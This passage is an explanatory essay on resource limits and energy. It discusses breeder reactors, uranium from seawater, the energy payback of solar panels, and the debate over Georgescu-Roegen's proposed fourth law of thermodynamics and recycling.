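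The mining would be large but not absurd. Weinberg's reactors would use about 40 tons of uranium and thorium a day. At 3 grams per ton of rock, that means mining about 13 million tons of rock a day. The world's coal mines now produce about twice that weight daily, and their coal supplies less than a fifth as much heat as the reactors would.

### The exceptions

Goeller and Weinberg extended the argument from fuel to materials in "The Age of Substitutability" (1976). An earlier lecture version, *Age of substitutability* (1975), was subtitled "what do we do when the mercury runs out", and mercury was their test case. They also calculated the average composition of all the non-renewable resources people extract, including fuels, and called this imaginary material "demandite". Most of it was fossil fuel, so replacing minerals was mostly a problem of replacing energy.

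One of their exceptions was fossil fuels, from which the chemical industry makes plastics and other carbon compounds. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, saw no plausible substitute for this use, and wrote that no known chemical process apart from photosynthesis makes hydrocarbons from carbon dioxide. This is mistaken, because chemists have known since the early twentieth century how to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen over a nickel catalyst, and electricity can split the hydrogen from water. The process takes a lot of energy, which Weinberg's reactors were supposed to supply.

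Phosphorus, another exception, is harder to replace because every living cell needs it. Ayres points out that it has only one significant mineral source, apatite, and that soil quickly locks up the phosphorus in fertiliser in insoluble compounds. He expected the ore to last a couple of hundred years. However, ordinary rock contains about 0.1% phosphorus, roughly twenty times as much as it does copper. Miners now extract roughly 30 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, and getting that much from ordinary rock would mean digging about 30 billion tonnes. If each tonne took as much energy as a tonne of 0.5% copper ore does now, the total would be about 8 billion gigajoules a year, roughly what ammonia production uses. Making the acid to dissolve the phosphorus would take additional energy. This would be expensive and very destructive, but the estimate suggests that even the supply of phosphorus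 depends on energy and rock and has no absolute limit.

Such calculations cannot replace a full study. Neumayer (2000), in *Scarce or Abundant?*, called energy the only real limiting factor in the long run, but knew of no serious attempt to calculate whether an abundant energy source could make up for depleted materials on a large scale. He found "more or less optimistic statements" instead.

### How a breeder works

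When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. One of these must split another nucleus to keep the chain reaction going. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction but can absorb a spare neutron:

uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

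The last two steps are radioactive decays, with half-lives of 24 minutes and 2.4 days. Plutonium-239 can sustain a chain reaction, so the spare neutron has turned a nucleus that was useless as fuel into a useful one. Some of this conversion happens in every ordinary reactor.

The breeding ratio, B, is the number of new fuel nuclei that a reactor makes for each one it destroys. If B is less than 1 and operators keep recycling the new fuel, each original fuel nucleus leads in the end to

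1 + B + B² + B³ + … = 1/(1 − B)

nuclei destroyed. A ratio of 0.6 therefore stretches the original fuel 2.5 times, and a ratio of 0.9 stretches it ten times. Once B reaches 1, the series has no ceiling, and the reactor can continue until the uranium-238 runs out. A breeder is a reactor that reaches this point.

Breeding takes plenty of neutrons. By Weinberg's figures, plutonium releases about 2.9 neutrons for each fast neutron it absorbs. One continues the reaction and one makes a replacement nucleus, which leaves about 0.9 for losses and surplus fuel. With slow neutrons the yield is only about 2.1, which leaves about 0.1. Water slows neutrons down, so plutonium breeders need a different coolant. Most use liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water.

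Thorium can breed with slow neutrons because it turns into uranium-233, which yields about 2.25 neutrons for each one it absorbs. Breeding requires more than two, a margin so thin that a British measurement of 2.18 alarmed Weinberg, since it would have made breeding in his preferred design essentially impossible. The reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which was cooled by ordinary water, later bred fuel from thorium. It ran on thorium and uranium-233 from 1977 to 1982 and finished with about 1.4% more nuclear fuel than it started with.

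An ordinary reactor gets about 500 gigajoules (GJ) of heat from a kilogram of natural uranium. Splitting every nucleus would release about 78,000 GJ, roughly 160 times as much. Breeder reactors would lose some material in each round of reprocessing, so engineers usually quote about 60 times the heat an ordinary reactor gets, or 30,000 GJ.

Breeder reactors would first use uranium that has already been mined. Enrichment plants, which concentrate uranium-235 for ordinary reactors, have left behind more than a million tonnes of almost pure uranium-238. At 30,000 GJ per kilogram, a million tonnes would yield as much energy as the world now uses in about 50 years.

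The number of breeders can't grow quickly, though. A plant that produces one gigawatt of electricity splits about a tonne of fuel a year. With a breeding ratio of 1.2, it gains 0.2 tonnes a year. If the reactor and its reprocessing plant together hold 5 tonnes of plutonium, it takes 25 years to gain enough to start a second plant. Weinberg thought a breeder economy needed doubling times of around ten years.

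Breeder reactors also depend on the small amount of uranium-235 that has not yet decayed, which supplies the neutrons to start converting uranium-238 into plutonium. Weinberg (1977), in *Can the Sun Replace Uranium?*, called fission "a fluke" because nearly all the uranium-235 would have decayed if humans had evolved two billion years later. People would then need particle accelerators to make the first plutonium.

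### Hammers made with hammers

Nuclear engineers advertised breeders as reactors that "produce more fuel than they consume". Georgescu-Roegen thought this was the most popular fallacy about getting low entropy for nothing. He wrote that a breeder is "in no way different from a plant which produces hammers" with the help of some hammers. The plant may end the day with more hammers than it started with, but it has used up steel and power to make them.

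He was right about the physics. The slogan is true only if you count plutonium and leave out uranium-238. Each time a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron and decays into plutonium, it gives off a little energy, so the plutonium holds slightly less than the uranium and the neutron did together. When the plutonium splits, it releases the rest of that energy, which can't be used again. A breeder therefore reduces the total exergy of its fuel from the start, as the second law requires.

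Georgescu-Roegen's objection refutes the slogan about breeder reactors, but it doesn't affect how much usable uranium there is. Breeders are well worth having if fissile fuel is scarce and the uranium they can convert into it is plentiful. He expected uranium-235 in ordinary reactors to last no longer than fossil fuels. Breeders would add the other 99.3% of the uranium and make it worthwhile to mine rock that is far too poor for ordinary reactors. By his own classification, the breeder would be an economy innovation.

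Georgescu-Roegen had better objections. Weinberg and a colleague, R. P. Hammond, had proposed building 32,000 breeders in 4,000 offshore parks, which would supply twenty billion people for millions of years with twice as much energy per head as Americans used. Georgescu-Roegen called this linear thinking because it assumed that everything else a society needs would grow in proportion. He added that even one breeder carried a risk of catastrophe, and that nobody had solved the problem of storing the waste. If each reactor lasted 60 years, builders would have to finish about three every two days forever, and the world has only about 440 reactors now. That much nuclear power would also release enough heat to affect the climate.

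Weinberg came to agree with part of this. He wrote in 1977 that the early enthusiasts had generally ignored the long-term implications of fission, and that a world run entirely on breeders would face formidable problems with safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. If the reactors in his 1959 paper bred plutonium, they would use enough for more than 6,000 such bombs every day. A society might reasonably refuse to handle that much plutonium, and this political choice would leave the energy in the rocks unused even though it was physically accessible.

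### A kilogram of uranium from the sea

Seawater contains about 3.3 parts per billion of uranium, so a kilogram is spread through about 300,000 tonnes of water. According to Nuclear News' *SuperCritical Materials licenses technology for uranium seawater extraction* (2026), the oceans hold roughly 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, more than a thousand times the identified reserves on land.

The minimum work needed to separate a kilogram of uranium from seawater at 25 °C is only about 0.24 megajoules. This is about the same as for a kilogram of copper in 0.5% ore, partly because uranium atoms are heavier, so a kilogram contains fewer of them. As with copper, the difficulty is handling everything mixed in with the metal. A kilogram of uranium is dispersed through about 300,000 tonnes of seawater, and lifting that much water by one metre takes about 3,000 megajoules, more than 12,000 times the minimum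 work of separation.

| | Ordinary reactor | Breeder with losses | Every nucleus split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from 1 kg of natural uranium (GJ) | 500 | 30,000 | 78,000 |
| Heat divided by the work of lifting the water 1 m | 170 | 10,000 | 26,000 |
| Years the ocean's uranium could supply all present world energy use | 3,750 | 225,000 | 585,000 |

The last row assumes that people could recover all the uranium. In practice, its concentration in the sea would fall as they extracted it. At half the present concentration, each kilogram would require twice as much water.

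An ordinary nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity. Even with perfect pumps and complete recovery of the uranium, lifting the seawater that supplies its fuel by about 55 metres would use all of that electricity. With only a tenth of the uranium recovered, the limit would be 5.5 metres, and pushing water through a dense filter can easily take as much work as lifting it that far. Designers of extraction plants therefore prefer to let ocean currents move the water.

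Coastal power stations already pump seawater for cooling. If a one-gigawatt breeder warms its cooling water by 10 °C, it needs about 1.2 billion tonnes of water a year, which contains nearly 4 tonnes of uranium. The breeder uses only about 1 tonne a year, so it could in principle get all its fuel by extracting a little over a quarter of the uranium in its cooling water. An ordinary plant of the same size needs around 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, but its cooling water contains only about 5 tonnes.

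Rivers keep adding uranium to the sea, roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, which is less than a sixth of what today's reactors need. In breeder reactors with normal losses, the same amount would yield about half of the world's present energy use. Better reactors can thus get much more energy from this natural flow of uranium without increasing it.

### Fibres and electrodes

Most experiments use plastic fibres carrying chemical groups that bind dissolved uranium. Workers leave the fibres in the sea for weeks, haul them out, wash the uranium off with a chemical solution and put them back. American laboratories have collected about 3 to 5 grams of uranium per kilogram of fibre after eight weeks in filtered seawater at 20 °C. Results in the open sea tend to be worse because algae and barnacles grow on the fibres. Vanadium dissolved in the seawater takes up many of the binding sites.

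In a Japanese trial between 1999 and 2001, researchers hung 350 kilograms of treated fabric several kilometres offshore and collected about a kilogram of uranium in 240 days. In 2018, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and the company LCW Supercritical Technologies announced that they had used acrylic fibres to produce five grams of yellowcake, the uranium oxide that mines sell, from seawater. Chien Wai, one of the company's chemists, said waste yarn would work as the raw material.

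An electric current can also draw the uranium out. In 2025 Shuangyin Wang of Hunan University and colleagues described a cell with two copper electrodes, both of which collect uranium. In tests on about a litre of natural seawater at a time, the cell removed all the uranium from East China Sea water and 85% from South China Sea water. A larger set of cells removed more than 90% from 100 litres in 58 hours. The team estimated the cost at $83 per kilogram of uranium, compared with about $205 for fibres and $360 for earlier electrical methods. Mined uranium sold for roughly $165 to $220 a kilogram in 2025.

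If $83 a kilogram is right, the sea is already a cheaper source of uranium than mines, but the figure is best read as the cost of the electrochemistry, with most of the cost of a real plant still unknown. The estimate is extrapolated to a kilogram from 100 litres of seawater, which contain only a third of a milligram of uranium. It works out to less than three hundredths of a cent per tonne of water, while desalination plants, which also have to bring in, filter and discharge seawater, typically charge about 50 cents a tonne. Even if the whole $83 went on pumping, with electricity at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would lift the water only about 3.4 metres.

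### Breeders and seawater uranium in 2026

Breeders would make the price of uranium almost irrelevant. At $1,000 a kilogram, uranium would add about 2 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from an ordinary reactor and about 0.03 cents from a breeder. But at $200 a kilogram, uranium adds only 0.4 cents in an ordinary reactor. A breeder can't save much more than that, and its sodium systems and reprocessing have cost far more. Cheap uranium from the sea would further weaken the case for breeders, because ordinary reactors could run on it for thousands of years at today's scale.

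Few countries have therefore persisted with them. France closed its 1,200-megawatt Superphénix in the late 1990s after years of breakdowns and protests, and Japan's Monju hardly ran again after a sodium leak in 1995. Russia has the longest record, with two sodium-cooled reactors at Beloyarsk in the Urals that have supplied the grid since 1980 and 2015 respectively. The older one has the technology of a breeder but uses enriched uranium and makes less new fuel than it consumes. China started up a 600-megawatt reactor at Xiapu in 2023 and has published little about its performance. India began building a 500-megawatt breeder at Kalpakkam in 2004 and was still bringing it into service more than twenty years later. No country yet gets a large share of its electricity from uranium-238 in the way Weinberg expected.

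Extraction from seawater is at an even earlier stage. Chinese state-linked institutions announced that they had collected about a kilogram of uranium using a test platform in the South China Sea, according to TechRadar's *China has extracted 1000g of uranium from just seawater*. This is roughly as much as the Japanese trial collected two decades earlier, though the platform also let the researchers test materials against currents, corrosion and marine growth. They published no figures for cost, efficiency or energy return.

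Nobody has yet produced uranium from seawater commercially, but in July 2026 the US Department of Energy granted SuperCritical Materials, a Texas company, an exclusive licence for the fibre process developed at Pacific Northwest. Reuters' *US company seeks to produce uranium for nuclear energy from seawater* (2026) reports that the company plans to produce 839 tonnes of uranium a year at its first plant, starting as early as 2030 or 2031. That is a little over 1% of what the world's reactors use. Even if the fibres caught every atom of uranium, the plant would need about 8,000 cubic metres of seawater a second, almost half the flow of the Mississippi. At 4 grams of uranium per kilogram of fibre every eight weeks, it would also need about 35,000 tonnes of fibre. When it announced the licence, the company had raised $4.5 million privately and had not made a final investment decision.

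## Solar power: drawing on a flow instead of a store

No commercial plant extracts uranium from seawater yet, but solar panels produced about 2,700 terawatt-hours in 2025, nearly 9% of the world's electricity. Georgescu-Roegen recommended sunlight because using it depletes nothing, but he had doubts about the equipment that collects it.

### The size and quality of the flow

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the whole globe, day and night, and radiates roughly the same amount back to space as infrared. Thermal radiation with energy E and temperature T carries entropy of 4E/(3T). Sunlight from a source at 5,800 K therefore brings in about 0.055 watts per kelvin for each square metre, and infrared at 255 K takes away about 1.25, or 23 times as much. Wind, rain, plants and solar panels all depend on this difference in entropy between incoming and outgoing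 radiation. The Earth emits about 23 low-energy photons (particles of light) for each high-energy photon it absorbs.

*The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros et al., 2025) puts the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 10¹⁷ watts and the power used by all the world's machines at about 10¹³ watts, about 80% of it from fossil fuels. More exactly, about 174,000 terawatts arrive and people use about 19, or one part in 9,000. By Georgescu-Roegen's figures, the share was one part in 26,500 in 1975. Energy use has nearly tripled since then, while the flow of sunlight has stayed the same.

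People already use some of this flow. Halloy and colleagues estimate that plants store about 10¹⁴ watts as new growth, and that farming and forestry take about a tenth of that, roughly as much power as all machines use.

### Feasible and viable technologies

In the late 1970s Georgescu-Roegen argued that a device can work well and still be unable to support an economy. According to Mayumi, Georgescu-Roegen called any known procedure for achieving a material purpose a feasible recipe. He defined a technology as a set of feasible recipes, with at least one for every commodity needed to maintain its equipment, people and land. He considered a technology viable if an economy based on it could run steadily for as long as the environment provided enough energy and matter.

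Heating a house with solar panels is a feasible recipe. For solar power to be viable, its energy must also make the replacement panels, as well as the furnaces and saws in the panel factory. If collectors gather E units of energy a year, making new collectors takes C units and making all the other equipment takes K, then viability requires

E > C + K

The factories must also turn out collectors and machines at least as fast as the old ones wear out.

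Georgescu-Roegen thought solar collectors failed this test. People made them with coal, oil and gas, so he called solar technology a parasite that would disappear when those fuels ran out. Jakimowicz (2023), in *The Material Entropy and the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics*, describes the two technologies he thought had passed. One was fire, because a small flame can set a forest alight. The other was the coal-fired steam engine, which helps miners dig the coal and ore for more engines. Georgescu-Roegen called them Promethean, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, and thought solar power might become the third.

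People who disliked his economics shared this doubt. Petr Beckmann, an engineer who campaigned for nuclear power, thought solar energy useful for heating houses and water but wrote that it "is not self-sustaining", because it could not supply the energy to make its own collectors. By contrast, Denis Hayes's 1977 pamphlet *Energy The Solar Prospect* forecast that, with an unprecedented worldwide effort, humanity could get 75% of its energy from sunlight, wind, water and plants by 2025. That was far too optimistic, since fossil fuels still supply about 80%. But a slow transition doesn't show that panels can't reproduce themselves. Testing that requires comparing the energy they deliver with the energy it takes to make them.

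### How to measure the energy return

A solar panel's energy payback time is the energy invested in it divided by its output in a year. To find the energy invested, analysts add up the fuel burned for every step in making the panel, including the fuel burned in power stations to supply electricity. Smelters heat quartz with carbon to make crude silicon, chemical plants purify it, and other factories melt it into crystals, saw these into wafers and turn the wafers into cells. Analysts also count the energy used to make the glass, the aluminium frame, the mounting and the inverter, which converts the panel's direct current to alternating current for the grid.

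Analysts measure the energy invested in a solar panel as fuel and its output as electricity. A typical fuel-burning power station turns about 35% of its heat into electricity, so they usually divide the panel's output by 0.35 to find how much fuel it saves. This nearly triples the apparent energy return.

Suppose a solar system rated at 1 kilowatt takes 15 gigajoules (GJ) of fuel to make, a reasonable round figure for current silicon panels. In a sunny place it produces about 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or 5.4 GJ of electricity, which saves about 15 GJ of fuel. The system therefore saves as much fuel as it took to make in about one year. If we counted the electricity produced instead of the fuel saved, the figure would be 2.8 years.

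In 1976 L. P. Hunt estimated that silicon cells would take about 12 years to generate the energy used to make them. The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, a German research centre, now estimates around one year in Europe. Much of the improvement comes from using less silicon. A kilowatt of panels needed about 16 kilograms in the mid-2000s and needs about 2 now, because the wafers are thinner, the saws waste less and each cell produces more power. Purifying 2 kilograms takes about 110 kilowatt-hours, which the finished panels generate in less than a month.

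### What belongs in the sum

EROI depends as much on what analysts count as on the panels. The table continues the example over 30 years, with output falling by half a percent a year. The cloudy site produces 950 kilowatt-hours in the first year. The batteries can hold half of an average day's output and lose a tenth of the energy that passes through them. Making them takes 1 GJ of fuel per kilowatt-hour of capacity, and they need replacing once.

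| Method of counting | EROI, sunny site | EROI, cloudy site |
|---|---|---|
| Output as fuel saved | 29 | 18 |
| Output as electricity | 10 | 6.4 |
| Output as electricity, with batteries | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Batteries for the night reduce the return by about a quarter at the sunny site. Storing summer electricity for the winter is much harder. Hydrogen can do it, but making the gas, storing it and turning it back into electricity loses about two thirds of the energy. If a quarter of the output had to go through hydrogen, the system would lose about a sixth of its output, and building the tanks and generators would take additional energy.

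Some published estimates are far lower. Pedro Prieto and Charles Hall calculated an EROI of 2.45 for Spanish solar farms of the late 2000s, counting the energy used for fences, roads, guards and insurance as well as for the panels. In 2016, Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk put the figure for Switzerland at 0.8, which would mean that solar panels there take more energy than they return. Marco Raugei and colleagues replied that this was about ten times too low. They found that the estimate used old data, counted some inputs twice, and was compared with a figure for nuclear power that included fewer kinds of input.

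The energy attributed to labour was one of the disputed items in the Swiss estimate, the most pessimistic for solar power. Georgescu-Roegen, the best-known sceptic of solar power, had himself objected to this kind of accounting. Mayumi reproduces his argument that adding an energy equivalent for labour counts the same energy twice and leads to absurd results when combined with prices.

A wide boundary is still legitimate if one applies it to every energy source, since oilfields need roads and guards too. In *Renewing power*, a Lund University dissertation, Roos argues for including global inequalities within the boundary, at a time when there are reports of miserable working conditions in the solar industry. This is a good reason to ask who is harmed by the production of cheap panels, but the answer can't be expressed as an energy ratio.

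### Could panels make panels?

Georgescu-Roegen's test depends on how much solar electricity it would take to make a panel without any fossil fuel. Suppose that three quarters of the 15 GJ is fuel for generating electricity. A solar-powered factory would need only the electricity itself, about 3.9 GJ. The remaining 3.75 GJ is fuel for furnaces and vehicles and carbon for the smelters. Replacing it with hydrogen or another synthetic fuel, at 1.5 units of electricity per unit of fuel, would take another 5.6 GJ. The total of 9.5 GJ is less than two years' output at the sunny site. Over 30 years, the panels would produce enough energy to replace themselves about sixteen times.

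No step in making a solar panel chemically requires a fossil fuel. Purifying silicon, growing crystals and smelting aluminium already run on electricity. Furnaces can melt glass electrically, though most burn gas. Silicon smelters need carbon to remove the oxygen from quartz, but they can use charcoal, as smelters in Brazil have long done.

In the early 1980s, the American company Solarex tried using solar power to make solar panels. It covered the roof of a factory in Frederick, Maryland, with about 200 kilowatts of its own panels and called the factory a "solar breeder". The purified silicon, glass and aluminium still came from elsewhere. Nobody has run the whole chain, from quarry to finished panel, on solar power alone. Most of the world's panels come from China, which gets more than half of its electricity from coal.

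Mayumi compared the price of solar energy under different arrangements and found that, under some conditions, making collectors with fossil energy is cheaper than making them with solar energy. A manufacturer with access to cheap coal power may therefore use it even if solar power would do. The energy factories use today is evidence about prices, and doesn't settle whether panels are parasites on fossil fuels or could support themselves.

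Georgescu-Roegen was nevertheless right about the industry of his own time. If a panel takes T years to repay the energy used to make it, and the number of panels grows by a fraction g each year, then making the new panels takes roughly g × T of the existing panels' output. With a payback time of 12 years, an industry growing faster than about 8% a year uses more energy than it delivers. The solar industry grew much faster than that for decades. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University calculated in 2013 that it had probably become a net supplier of electricity only in about 2012. With a payback time of one year and growth of 30% a year, new panels take about 30% of the output, leaving 70% for the rest of the economy.

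That long deficit came from rapid growth, not from panels being unable to produce enough energy to replace themselves. Even with Hunt's 12-year payback time, a panel that lasted 24 years would have returned twice the energy used to make it. In energy terms, the prediction that solar technology could not outlast fossil fuel was doubtful when Georgescu-Roegen made it and is wrong now.

Mayumi still called the question open in the late 1990s. In 2023, Jakimowicz concluded that solar power was the closest to becoming the third Promethean technology but had not yet done so, and cited rising cell efficiencies as a sign that a breakthrough was near. But efficiency is the wrong measure, because passing the test also depends on how much energy it takes to make the cell. A cell that converts 15% of the light can therefore pass when one three times as efficient fails.

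### Ceilings on efficiency and the fall in cost

Any device that turns sunlight into work has to get rid of the entropy that came with the light. If T is the temperature of the source and T0 that of the surroundings, the highest possible efficiency is

1 − (4/3)(T0/T) + (1/3)(T0/T)⁴

With surroundings at 290 K and the Sun at 5,800 K, this limit is 93.3%, slightly below the Carnot factor of 95%, because radiation carries a third more entropy than the same amount of heat conducted at the same temperature. The limit assumes that mirrors or lenses make the Sun appear to fill the whole sky. Without them, even a perfect stack of different solar cells stays below 70%.

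An ordinary solar cell has a much lower efficiency limit. In its semiconductor, a photon can free an electron only if its energy is at least equal to the band gap. Weaker photons pass through, while stronger ones free an electron but lose their surplus energy as heat. In silicon, about a fifth of the sunlight's energy is in photons that are too weak, and about a third becomes surplus heat. A smaller gap would allow the cell to use more photons but waste more of each one's energy. William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the best compromise in 1961, also accounting for the light that a cell must itself emit. For the standard spectrum of sunlight at ground level, the maximum efficiency is 33.7%, at a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts. Silicon has a gap of 1.12 electronvolts and a limit of about 29.4%.

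The Chinese company Longi reached 27.8% efficiency with a silicon cell in 2025, and silicon cells can hardly improve further. Engineers get past the limit by stacking materials. In a tandem cell, a layer of perovskite, a crystal that is easy to make in thin films, absorbs the higher-energy photons and lets the lower-energy ones through to the silicon underneath. Longi's tandem cell reached 34.85% in the same year, more than any single-junction cell can reach. Jakimowicz reports 47.6% for a cell with four junctions under sunlight concentrated 665 times, a record from 2022. Such cells are expensive, and perovskites have not yet been shown to last for decades outdoors.

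Georgescu-Roegen's warning about extrapolation applies fully here. Commercial panels now convert about 23% of the light that hits them, so no design can make them more than four times as efficient. But their price has fallen about a thousandfold, from over $100 a watt in 1976, in today's money, to roughly 10 cents in 2025. Efficiency rose only about two and a half times over that period, which alone would have lowered the price to about $40.

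Most of the saving came from thinner wafers, cheaper silicon, larger factories and fewer broken cells. Each doubling of the total number of panels ever made has cut the price by a fifth or more. Physics also sets a minimum cost, but it is far below the current price. Reducing quartz to silicon takes at least 8.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or 17 kilowatt-hours for the silicon in a kilowatt of panels. At 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost about 50 cents. A kilowatt of panels costs $100, which mainly pays for labour, machinery, glass, metal and the energy wasted during production.

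### Jackson, Liebreich and endless growth

In 2018 Michael Liebreich argued that nothing in physics prevents the economy from growing forever, because people can combine unlimited knowledge with clean energy from the Sun or nuclear power. He also repeated the charge that Georgescu-Roegen had mistaken the Earth for an isolated system. Jackson refuted this charge using Georgescu-Roegen's 1971 book.

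Georgescu-Roegen had written that solar energy arrives "like a fine rain, almost a microscopic mist", so people need a lot of equipment to collect it, and equipment wears out. Jackson's reply added that a bigger economy has more capital to maintain, and that an infinite one would have infinite maintenance costs.

This is a valid objection to an economy whose physical equipment grows forever, but not to a large solar economy of constant size. A panel that lasts 30 years and generates the energy used to make it in two years needs less than a tenth of its output to replace itself, however many panels there are. The objection also doesn't settle whether the value of output can grow while the amount of equipment stays constant, because depreciation in financial accounts can rise without any more steel or glass wearing out.

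Jackson sees the real disagreement as whether economic value can separate from the use of energy and materials without limit. Liebreich believes it can, and Jackson, like Georgescu-Roegen and Daly, does not. By Jackson's figures, the carbon emitted per dollar of world output had fallen by 35% over half a century, but output had grown fivefold, so emissions had more than tripled. This record is a good reason to distrust easy promises, but it is weaker evidence about what is possible, because fossil fuel was cheap for most of that time and solar power was not. Having more solar energy would not settle whether a solar economy can keep growing in value.

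### Rate, land and materials

The rate at which sunlight arrives is a generous limit at today's scale, though continued growth in energy use would eventually reach it.

Long before that, people would run short of convenient places for solar panels. Halloy and colleagues point out that a fossil-fuel power station can deliver a billion watts, while solar panels need between 10 and 100 square kilometres to deliver the same power. They propose adding area and time to EROI, since a source can return plenty of energy but do so over too large an area or too slowly. They conclude that a lasting society would have to run at low power, use little purified metal, and shrink to a steady size.

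At an average of 10 watts per square metre of ground, a cautious estimate, supplying all 19 terawatts would take 1.9 million square kilometres. That is nearly the size of Mexico, or 1.3% of the world's land. Farmers grow crops on about eight times as much. Less land would be needed in practice, because electric motors and heat pumps do the same work as engines and boilers with much less energy, and panels can go on roofs. But the land is unevenly spread, so crowded, cloudy countries would have to import solar energy or use another source.

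Georgescu-Roegen worried more about materials. In Georgescu-Roegen (1979), *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation*, he attacked the "energetic" dogma that only energy counts and insisted that "matter matters, too." The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which continues Daly's work, makes the same case in *Terrestrial and Solar Resources in a Steady State Economy*. It compares solar collectors to a net that people must build and repair from the Earth's shrinking stock of concentrated materials. Sunlight is useless without collectors, so the materials for them are the limiting factor.

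Whether that is true depends on the material. Panels that run at 18% of their rated power on average would need a total rating of about 105 terawatts to supply 19 terawatts, some 35 times what existed at the end of 2025. The silicon and glass come from sand and quartz, which are abundant, but silver is scarcer. At the current 10 grams or so per kilowatt, 105 terawatts of panels would contain about a million tonnes of silver, well over the world's reserves of roughly 600,000 tonnes. Copper conducts nearly as well, and some manufacturers already sell cells with copper contacts instead. The wiring of the solar farms takes about 3 kilograms of copper per kilowatt, or 315 million tonnes for all the panels, which is about a third of present copper reserves. Batteries and a larger grid would need more copper.

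These amounts are large but not impossible for a single building programme. Replacing the panels as they wear out would be harder. If panels last 30 years, 3.5 terawatts of them would need replacing each year, about three times what the world's factories can now make. Unless most of the copper in the wiring was recycled from old solar farms, the replacements would also need 10 million tonnes of newly mined copper a year, almost half of what mines now produce.

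## Recycling: whether matter runs down as energy does

Replacing worn-out solar farms in a fully solar world would take about 10 million tonnes of new copper a year, or about 1 million if recyclers recovered 90% of the copper from the old ones. Georgescu-Roegen thought that no amount of energy could reduce this to zero. In the late 1970s he proposed a law of nature to explain why, which he called the fourth law of thermodynamics.

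### The proposed fourth law

The law applies to systems that are closed to matter, such as the Earth. Jakimowicz, who defends it, lists five wordings that he considers equivalent, including that complete recycling is impossible and that a closed system can't do work forever at a constant rate. Georgescu-Roegen reasoned that friction, corrosion and wear keep scattering matter, as when a tyre leaves rubber dust along a road. He considered such dust lost for good, but used the term "garbojunk" for scrap metal, broken glass and waste paper, which people can still collect and recycle. The Earth's materials would eventually form a uniform, useless mixture.

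On this view, even a solar economy must run down. Sunlight keeps arriving, but collectors, wires and furnaces wear out, and each generation of equipment loses some of its material as dust.

Jakimowicz supports the law with figures for iron. The United States produced 2 billion tons between 1870 and 1950, or 13.5 tons for each person alive in 1950, but only about 8 tons per person were still in use by then. He counts the rest as irretrievably lost to rust, wear and waste in production. But rust is iron oxide, much like iron ore, and iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust. The figures show that the rust wasn't collected, but they don't prove that collecting it is impossible.

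### The quarrel with Daly

Herman Daly wanted a steady-state economy, with a constant population and a constant stock of goods, both maintained with as little material and energy as possible. Georgescu-Roegen agreed that growth had to stop, but in 1975 he called the steady state a "topical mirage". He reasoned that a constant economy would exhaust finite resources, and that a shrinking one would too unless it shrank towards nothing.

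Georgescu-Roegen also doubted that such an economy could stay constant. As ores became poorer, people would have to keep changing their techniques, and the right inventions would have to arrive on time. Daly admitted he had no way to work out the best size for the population or the capital stock. Georgescu-Roegen concluded that Daly's own arguments favoured a declining economy over a stationary one.

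Daly could have answered that an economy that ran on sunlight and recycled all its materials would use up no finite stock. The fourth law ruled this out. In 1975 Georgescu-Roegen had only suggested that physicists might one day recognise a law against everlasting systems, as they had recognised that perpetual motion is impossible. In *The Steady State and Ecological Salvation* (1977), he attributed the appeal of a stationary world to the attraction scholars have always felt to the absence of change.

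Daly conceded that a steady state would not last forever, but thought it would let an economy die of old age instead of from too much growth. His followers also accept that some material is lost, and CASSE's *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics* states that the second law rules out perfect recycling. According to the environmental website Resilience, Daly thought a circular economy could come close to a steady state only if it relied on natural cycles powered by the Sun and stayed within the biosphere's capacity. He and Georgescu-Roegen therefore disagreed less about physics than about whether a steady state is worth aiming for if it must eventually end.

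### Separating what has mixed

Physicists recognise no such fourth law. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whom Jakimowicz quotes but disagrees with, wrote that there is "fortunately, no law of increasing material entropy", because people can concentrate scattered materials if they supply energy, for example by taking nitrogen from the air and magnesium from the sea.

Carlo Bianciardi, Enzo Tiezzi and Sergio Ulgiati argued in 1993 that the known laws of physics allow complete recycling, given enough energy, though the process might produce more entropy than the biosphere could tolerate. Their 1996 reply to critics, *The 'recycle of matter' debate*, contrasts "physical principles" with "practical impossibility" in its subtitle.

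Mixing raises entropy, and McMahon and Mrozek are right that physics does not distinguish between the entropy of energy and that of matter. But recycling energy gains nothing, whereas copper atoms remain copper when scattered, and by the separation formula it takes little exergy to gather them again. Hammond and Winnett (2009) similarly point out in *The Influence of Thermodynamic Ideas on Ecological Economics* that the formula for exergy has a separate term for concentration, so matter is not simply analogous to energy.

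Sunlight can supply the exergy needed for recycling. Jakimowicz objects that this argument holds only if the Earth can exchange matter with space, but the opposite is closer to the truth, because scattered atoms can't escape from a closed system.

Sá Earp and Romeiro (2015) argue that every round of production and recycling must lose some "matter-energy", since otherwise it would be a perpetual motion machine. This confuses destroying exergy, which every round must do, with losing atoms, which no law requires.

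Kozo Mayumi, Georgescu-Roegen's former student, made a better objection. An ideal separation process, which uses only the minimum work, has to run infinitely slowly, so complete recycling by this method would take forever. But a plant can go faster by using more than the minimum work. If each pass recovered 90% of the copper still in a mixture, less than one atom would remain, on average, from an original 63.5 grams after 24 passes. Real processes usually recover a smaller share as the mixture becomes more dilute, which makes the last traces very expensive to recover, but industry doesn't need every atom.

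### Mining the waste

An economy could also recycle everything in the long run even if no recycling process is perfect. In *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, Ayres (1999) argued that the second law does not prevent total recycling, but that a stable system needs an outside source of exergy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material.

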